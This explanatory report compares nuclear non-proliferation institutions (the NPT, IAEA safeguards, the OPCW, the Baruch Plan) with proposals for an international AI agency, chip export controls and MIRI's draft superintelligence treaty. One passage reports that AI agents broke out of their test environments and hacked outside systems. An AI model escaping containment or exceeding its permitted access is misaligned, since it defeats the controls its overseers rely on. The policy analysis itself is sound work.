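# International institutions for advanced AI: the nuclear treaty model and the extension of the NATO treaty

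## Which treaty bodies are the models, and how do they work?

Since 2023, company heads, scholars, campaigners and UN officials have proposed that governments control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as they control nuclear technology. States would accept limits by treaty, and an international agency would check that they kept to them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at the AI company OpenAI, suggested an oversight body like it in their 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Other proposals borrow from the treaties on chemical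 and biological weapons, from joint research laboratories or from military alliances.

In these proposals, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some writers limit the term to systems that could be dangerous. Hatz, for example, uses a definition from Anderljung and colleagues that covers only highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

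Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal co-written by a PauseAI campaigner, gives 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical regulatory figure for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that speed, running without losses, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

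The comparison with nuclear technology is also strongest for compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but the largest training runs need many specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so some scholars would control chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who developed this approach, concede that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they emit no radiation, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to releasing a trained model for others to copy.

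### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most nuclear inspection rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. A non-proliferation treaty is meant to stop a technology from spreading while some states keep it. Article IX of the text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

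Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

Article III sets out how compliance with Article II is verified. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude an agreement with the IAEA to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspections. A state that joins today must begin negotiating the agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months. No party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material for peaceful use, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless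 the material comes under safeguards. Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, although all five have voluntarily accepted limited safeguards.

Two articles offer the non-nuclear-weapon states something in return for their restraint. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament. The drafting is lopsided, since Article VI has neither the deadlines nor the inspectorate that come with Article III. Hatz records the complaint that the nuclear regime stratified the world in this way, and the worry that a club of advanced AI states would do the same.

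Article X allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party has to tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it alone decides whether they meet this test. Amending the treaty is much harder than leaving it. Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board. The treaty's original term was twenty-five years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

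Nearly all states have committed by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten exceptions: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and five that belong to no nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

### How IAEA safeguards work

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. The NPT later gave the agency most of its inspection work. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator, defines safeguards in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons.

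A state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. For each plant, it also fills in a design questionnaire covering the plant's layout and the form, quantity and flow of the material inside. The state must provide preliminary information on a new plant as soon as it decides to build. The agency uses these answers to divide the plant into accounting areas and choose where it will measure the material.

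Accounting comes next, and it works like the stocktaking of a warehouse. For each area and period the agency computes the material unaccounted for:

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

The first three terms come from measurements and records, and the last from a physical count. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the result is rarely zero because every measurement has some error, and a state could try to hide a theft within that margin. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists other tricks that inspectors look for. An operator might understate what a plant received, install dummy fuel assemblies, or borrow material from another site until the inspectors leave.

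Inspectors then compare the accounts with what is at the plant. They count and weigh items, take samples, check seals and review camera footage. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the agency's figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

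How much checking is enough depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. The "conversion time" is the estimated time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon, if it already had the factories and had finished all the non-nuclear components.

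| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound; 1–3 months in irradiated fuel |
| High enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Together these figures set the inspection goals. At each plant, the agency wants to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity over the accounting period, and to detect a sudden removal in time for someone to act. Inspectors therefore make more frequent visits to material that is close to being usable in weapons.

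Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, shows that the significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often take it to be. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states already underfund it. The IAEA's figure is therefore partly a budget decision. A compute threshold would play a similar role in an AI treaty. It would be a measurable proxy for danger, and its level would determine how much inspection has to be paid for.

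The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, decides whether a state has met its obligations. The Director General reports to the Board. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. In June 2026, for instance, four Western governments brought the Board a resolution on Iran, which they introduced in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

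The IAEA cannot punish a state itself, but if its Board finds a breach, it can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, and each can veto action against itself or an ally.

### What the Additional Protocol added

Under the original system's standard arrangement, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors concentrated on the plants that a state had declared. Baker finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect secret plants, though in each known case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before the state had a weapon. Iraq came close enough to a bomb while under inspection to change policymakers' minds about the system.

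In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that binds a state once in force. A state with a protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, as well as its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to the IAEA's summary, inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at two or twenty-four hours' notice and can take environmental samples elsewhere. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) states that this "complementary" access is meant to establish that a state has no undeclared material and to resolve inconsistencies in its reports.

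Inspectors still need to know where to look. They rely on their own analysis and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share. The protocol made it politically easier to follow up these tips, and Baker notes that investigations of suspect sites are far more frequent where a protocol is in force.

According to Baker, the combination of agreement and protocol has no known major failure. That is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because at most a few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under it, and an undetected deception would not appear in the record.

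Coverage is also incomplete. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in June 2025, of which 144 also had an Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states, a quarter of all those without nuclear arms, had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. States with very little nuclear material can sign a lighter arrangement, the small quantities protocol. In 2005 the Board decided that the original wording of this protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old text, and its report on 2024 still included 15 of them.

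Where a state has both instruments, the agency can aim for what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The agency may be unable to reach this conclusion even for a cooperative state. In a statement to the Board on the 2025 results, the EU regretted that the agency had again been unable to reach it for Ukraine, where conditions outside the government's control kept inspectors from verifying some previously declared material.

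### Three contrasts: chemical weapons, biological weapons and the Baruch Plan

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a prohibition treaty, meaning that it forbids a technology to every party. Its 193 members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and research. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modelled it on the IAEA, oversees the destruction and inspects members. Some visits are routine, while others follow an allegation and are either fact-finding missions or "challenge inspections", which one member can request against another. All the members meet as a conference and elect an Executive Council of 41.

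The Biological Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Members exchange information voluntarily, hold review conferences on new science, and consult each other about suspected violations. Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspection powers have been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and that the lack of them undermined the biological convention, which failed to expose a large Soviet programme.

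The technologies also differ, which complicates the comparison. A reactor operator can account for plutonium by the gram, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a trace and destroy it before inspectors arrive. Some of the convention's weakness may therefore come from its subject, and a stronger text would not have fixed that part. Commercial secrecy also contributed. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' proprietary information, and AI developers could raise the same objection.

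The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, was earlier and more radical than any of these. It drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American study of the same year, and would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Such a monopoly simplifies inspection because any dangerous plant run by a country is itself a violation, so inspectors don't have to work out what its operators intend.

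The plan failed, and Hatz summarises two accounts of why. Zaidi and Dafoe point to the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the weapons from spreading to other countries. The two explanations are compatible, but the second is more directly relevant to AI because rivals will see a plan from the leading country as a way to keep its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also find some hope in the episode, because for a few years after 1945 serious people considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence, an idea they would normally have dismissed as naive.

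### NATO, and the functions a body can have

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. It does not inspect its members.

The international bodies proposed for AI would do quite different things, but six functions cover most of them. The examples include three bodies from outside arms control that appear often in the literature Hatz reviews: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

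| Function | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Assesses research so that governments can argue from shared findings | IPCC |
| Setting standards | Writes technical rules for states to apply at home | ICAO |
| Verifying | Gathers evidence on whether states keep their obligations | IAEA, OPCW |
| Enforcing | Imposes costs on a state in breach | UN Security Council |
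| Developing jointly | Builds or owns the technology on behalf of its members | CERN; the authority in the Baruch Plan |
| Defending collectively | Commits members to answer an attack on any one of them | NATO |

One organisation can combine several of these. The IAEA writes nuclear safety standards and carries out verification, but leaves enforcement to the Security Council. A call for an "IAEA for AI" can therefore mean an office that publishes standards or an inspectorate that can enter a building at two hours' notice. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review think copying any single institution would be a mistake, and several would build an AI regime from parts of different ones.

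## What would an AI agency modelled on the IAEA do?

Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" differ most in how much power they would give the agency. One of the earliest and strongest proposals came from a company that the agency would have inspected.

### What the proposals have asked for since 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority over every project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system. It would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave each country to decide what an AI system may say. Models well below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three men expected companies to adopt parts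 of the future rules voluntarily before individual countries made them compulsory. They also raised the possibility of a cap on the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by such an organisation, whereas the IAEA has no power to cap the growth of nuclear energy.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper itself predicts several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

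Altman returned to the comparison in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”*, reports that he wanted an organisation to coordinate risk assessment and transparency for powerful systems. That is a much weaker role than inspecting systems and restricting their release, though a short news report may not capture everything he had in mind. In July, in the *Financial Times*, he proposed a "simple framework" built on a US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, point out that he left out the UN.

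Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, want an agency that represents every region. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments strengthen their regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and they do not mention inspections. They would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies, because waiting for unanimity would prevent any progress. The agency would eventually need the United States and China, but it could start without them.

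Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (TIME, September 2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü backed the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. As chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson had earlier called for "binding, globally agreed regulations", which is more than a voluntary coalition could deliver. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that more than twenty countries, including Finland and Norway, have proposed an agency to oversee frontier AI.

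### An inspectorate backed by control of chips

Most of these proposals are a few paragraphs long. Belfield (2024) gives the most detailed design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. He calls his proposed agency the International AI Agency, almost the same name that Chesterman and Hall later gave to their milder proposal.

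A company planning a frontier training run would first notify its own government. Belfield uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which he describes as the emerging standard in national rules. He expects governments to raise it over time so that it covers only a few systems. Companies would have four duties, each becoming stricter as the risks grew.

| Subject | What the company does at first | What governments could require later |
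|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Gives notice of a planned frontier run | A risk assessment, and eventually official approval before the run starts |
| Security | Describes how it protects its buildings, networks and models | Fixed security levels, the highest of which should withstand an attack by a state |
| Data centres | Reports large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers | Anonymised usage reports to auditors, and later inspections |
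| Safety tests | Shares the results of its own tests | Independent tests, after which a regulator decides whether the company may release the model |

Belfield drew the middle column from requirements he saw as in force or emerging in 2024. The American requirements rested largely on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The agency would build on the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models. These institutes would agree on methods and share their results, and the agreed methods would become the agency's standards. The agency would then check whether companies and states kept to these standards, starting with public documents. For example, it would check whether a company had reached the level of security it had promised for a dangerous model. Next, it would monitor chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not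 reveal what the chips are computing.

Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, and only in the last stage. Belfield suggests that they could examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring. He keeps the visits this narrow to protect trade secrets. He calls inspections a long-term goal, and notes that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. An AI agency that took as long would begin full inspections in the late 2030s.

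The findings would go to different people. Governments receive the companies' notices, and auditors receive the usage reports. The safety institutes would share test results with each other in confidence and probably publish a version without sensitive details. Belfield does not say which body would make the most important finding, whether a state complies with the agency's standards. At the IAEA, the Board decides this. States would bargain hard over seats on an AI equivalent because a country found non-compliant would lose its supply of chips.

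That penalty would come from a separate treaty, which Belfield calls the Secure Chips Agreement and models on the export rule in Article III of the NPT. Parties to the chip treaty would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards, and could lift the restriction once it did. A registry would track the chips, and at a minimum would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield cites an estimate from his earlier work with colleagues that such chips make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so nearly all of the chip trade would be unaffected. A state could not easily avoid the restriction by stockpiling chips, since each new generation quickly makes the previous one uncompetitive.

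Like the IAEA, Belfield's proposed agency would both promote and control the technology it oversees. In return for accepting its controls, members would get help acquiring skills and computing infrastructure. The agency would also promote frontier AI as long as developers built it safely, so it would only partly share the aims of campaigners who want to stop frontier development.

Belfield admits several drawbacks. Export limits encourage smuggling and give excluded countries a reason to develop their own chips. States without access may resent the hierarchy, as many have resented the NPT's. He also thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, in which case its inspectors would never see the main rival's data centres.

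### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different body, the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would certify that a country's regulation met international standards and leave firms and individual AI projects to national regulators.

Some proposals are modelled on ICAO for aviation, the International Maritime Organization for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force for money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says these three monitor whether countries adopt the best regulations and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. ICAO audits a country's aviation authority, which inspects the airlines. This arrangement needs far fewer international staff than the IAEA's and raises fewer worries about trade secrets, but it works only as well as the national regulator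 does.

Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to get certified. To earn a certificate, a country would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. The founding members could also require a ban on exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could begin on their own and that the loss of trade would then push others to join. Governments have built such bodies quickly before. The IPS Journal article, written by a former OECD official, cites the money-laundering task force of 1989 and the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

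The import ban looks hard to enforce, much harder than stopping chip shipments. Manufacturers increasingly use AI in design or production, and a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car whether an unregulated model helped design its brakes.

Trager and colleagues also exclude states' military and intelligence AI, which they expect to need separate rules. This is nearly the opposite of nuclear safeguards, which are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A government could keep its most dangerous system outside the IAIO's oversight by placing it under military control.

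Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. He adds that the IAEA, unlike the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies, has a non-proliferation treaty, the NPT, behind it. He describes the three models fairly, but an IAIO whose members banned chip exports would have much the same enforcement tool as his own agency.

### A country without rules orders chips

A country with no rules on frontier AI might order 100,000 state-of-the-art chips for a new data centre. In 2024, Belfield named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that did not yet have effective regulation.

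Under Belfield's design, exporting countries that belong to the chip agreement would refuse the order. They would probably still sell a few chips to a university, because the agreement covers only large quantities. To get the full order, the importing country would have to pass laws on training runs and security, track its chips and accept monitoring by the agency. Once it complied, the exporters could ship the chips, and the agency would keep checking the data centre. If the operator later tampered with the monitoring, inspectors could discover this themselves, and the country might lose access to the next generation of chips.

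Under the IAIO, the outcome depends on which trade bans the founding members adopt, a choice Trager and colleagues leave to them. If they adopt the export ban, the country cannot buy the chips from any certified supplier. If they adopt only the import ban, it can buy the chips and build the data centre, but it cannot sell goods containing its AI to certified countries. Losing those sales would seriously harm a country that depends on software exports, but would hardly affect a government that wanted a powerful model for its own police.

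The two designs also differ after the country has passed its laws. The IAIO would certify the country but would not inspect the data centre. If the operator broke the rules, the outside world would learn of it only if the national regulator caught the operator or the IAIO's reviewers noticed that the regulator was not doing its job.

A determined government could try to avoid both systems by renting computing power abroad. Belfield's reporting duties would reveal a large rental, but his chip agreement restricts exports of hardware, so someone would still have to decide whether to block the job. Neither design has much leverage over the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because a threat to withhold chips would do little to pressure countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain.

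### Private firms hold the technology

Treaties bind states, but private companies build most frontier AI. Hatz lists the role of non-state developers among the usual objections to the nuclear comparison. Addressing the Human Rights Council in September 2026, UN human rights chief Volker Türk warned that very few men control AI and that their power has hardly any limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). If he is right, an agreement among governments might not bind the people who control AI.

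The usual reply is that every company operates on the territory of some state, which can regulate it. Under nuclear treaties, the government accepts the obligation and then makes plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material. AI companies may be even easier for states to oversee. Belfield expects only five to ten very large companies to matter at the frontier, and they need buildings, electricity and chips that a government can find. Trager and colleagues likewise propose judging each state on how well it controls its firms.

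Events in 2026 support the reply. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, reports that an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. The White House made both decisions. A government that can do this has power over the firms on its territory, but here one government held that power alone and foreign users had no say.

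The objection still has some force, because the firms know far more about their systems than regulators do. Chesterman and Hall call AI governance primarily a "public-private problem" and complain that many companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability for harm. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Türk has called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". An agency that could not examine the models itself would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell it.

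Accascina made a related criticism of the UN in July 2026. The UN has done a lot of work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, but all of it deals with the technology's effects on society, which he calls the demand side. The UN has no meaningful presence on the supply side, where companies build and release frontier models, and no multilateral body employs technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. British and American government institutes already test models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance.

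As a modest remedy, he proposes that the UN form a small evaluation unit from resources it already has, such as its computing centre, and invite the companies to extend their existing agreements to it. He thinks they would have reasons to accept, since a UN evaluation would give them a credential that counts outside the US and UK and spare them a separate deal with every country. These reasons are plausible for a company that expects to pass. But the unit would have no right of entry, and a company with a worrying model could decline.

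Accascina concedes that the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, show little interest in letting in a multilateral body. He answers that nuclear capability was similarly concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union in 1953, yet the IAEA began work four years later because both came to prefer being able to see what the other was doing. This precedent is weaker than he suggests, because safeguards never became compulsory for either power, while an AI agency would have to start by inspecting the two leading countries.

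### Does the 2023 case against the nuclear model still hold?

The best-known critique appeared a month after OpenAI's post. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that AI is the wrong kind of technology for the IAEA's model. They still call the agency's record "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s.

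They wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by contrast, had shown what nuclear weapons could do before governments founded the IAEA. Belfield replies that regular testing of models would produce the missing evidence, so governments need not wait for it before they start. Some evidence has since emerged by accident. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, notes that within a few months AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments and hacked into outside systems.

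These incidents show that developers can lose control of an AI system, but not that such a system could end humanity. Estimates of that risk remain guesses. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's figure as 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. Garton Ash reports that Hinton has also said 50 percent, because he had no idea how to estimate the real number. Afina and Lewis are therefore still right about existential risk in the strict sense. But a threat short of extinction can justify an inspectorate, as it did when governments created the OPCW to deal with weapons that could kill thousands.

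Afina and Lewis also argued that AI has no physical bottleneck because it is essentially software, whereas a nuclear bomb requires special materials that leave traces inspectors can detect. They acknowledged that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers, but gave this little weight. Their argument is much weaker now, at least for the largest systems. Belfield calculates that if past trends continue, a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

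There are also few suppliers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item that the main nuclear export-control group watches, but one to three for many steps in making AI chips. According to the Korea Times article, which gives no source, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Belfield admits that his argument would weaken if better algorithms cut the compute that developers need, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites.

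The point about containment has held up best. A trained model is a file, so once a developer publishes it or a thief copies it, no inspector can get it back, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Belfield's rules on security and release are meant to prevent this, but his agency could do little once a model is out. A state that obtains one stolen bomb still has to produce or steal more material for the next, whereas a model can be copied again for almost nothing. An agency could therefore control the training of frontier models much better than their spread.

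Afina and Lewis also worried that talk of catastrophe distracts governments from harm that AI already does, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. An agency built to OpenAI's 2023 plan would leave national governments to deal with most of that harm. The IPS Journal article makes a similar criticism of the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026, where the briefing left out AI's social and economic consequences. These concerns are a reason to want other institutions alongside an inspectorate, and they count against the inspectorate itself only if governments have the time and money for just one institution.

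The alternatives that Afina and Lewis preferred are fairly close to some of the later designs. They suggested that regulators approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and Belfield's final check before release would work in much the same way. They also wanted an international body like the IPCC to gather evidence, possibly within an existing agency such as the International Telecommunication Union. Governments have since set up something like this evidence-gathering body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026. The international inspectorate still exists only in proposals.

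## What would a treaty limiting or banning advanced AI require?

An inspectorate needs rules to check. Anyone drafting those rules for AI must first decide whether they should bind every state equally.

### Non-proliferation or prohibition

A non-proliferation treaty for AI would let some states keep developing frontier systems, while the others would either not have the technology or receive it on conditions. A prohibition treaty would stop all states, including the United States and China, from developing these systems.

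Whether a treaty should exempt the leading states depends largely on which danger it is meant to prevent. If the main worry is that terrorists or a reckless government will get hold of a powerful model, it helps to keep the number of holders small, and the leading states can keep what they have. If the main worry is that developers will lose control of their own systems, it matters much less who the developers are, and exempting the most advanced ones would exempt those most likely to cause an accident.

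The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wrote the fullest draft of a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

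Scher and colleagues want more than non-proliferation because they think a single failure could be catastrophic. The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons, and the world has survived that. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of even one superintelligence by a non-party to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also doubt that a halt by the leading countries alone would last. They roughly estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up within six months of an American pause, and someone else within perhaps a couple of years of a joint American and Chinese pause.

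Banning superintelligence is easier than nuclear disarmament in one respect, because nobody has to give up a system they already own. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology early. But blinding lasers were never the basis of an industry, whereas with AI, governments would have to halt profitable research because of a danger that nobody has observed.

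The MIRI draft combines a universal ban on superintelligence with a non-proliferation rule that bars non-parties from owning large numbers of AI chips. It also gives two states far more power than the rest.

### Limits on training

Article I of the MIRI draft treaty would commit each party not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, parties would also have to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards it. In the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promise only not to help others get nuclear weapons, whereas parties to the MIRI draft would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in states outside the treaty.

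Article II defines superintelligence as an AI system so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that test to a system that does not exist yet, so there is also a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. As under the Baruch Plan, inspectors would not have to work out what a developer intended. The drawback is that a company that overran the limit while training a translation model would fall into the same legal category as one that was actually trying to build superintelligence.

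Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs need none. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. The popular version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same figures. It is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In both versions, the drafters call their numbers guesses that need further study.

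The ban would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. Belfield puts the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because developers had already published many of them and couldn't recall the copies, but nobody could train them much further.

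Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it. They chose to limit compute instead, and set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that states have previously accepted caps below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these precedents show that states can agree to a cap, but don't show that a cap on AI training would work.

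Suppose a laboratory in Brazil wants to use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that reads chest scans. The laboratory would have to report the plan to the treaty's technical body and give the body's staff access to the code and data. It could use only training techniques from an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the site, and the laboratory could not begin until both had approved in writing. The technical body could speed this up by granting an exemption for medical technology, but either government could veto the exemption.

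The *If Anyone Builds It* version is more lenient on this point. It would let the laboratory start if the agency had not replied within thirty days, although the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

### Limits on chips

Article V would require any group of connected or co-located AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a facility that the state had declared and other parties could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals, but a single GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's larger servers, would exceed it. The book had suggested eight H100s as a clearly safe limit.

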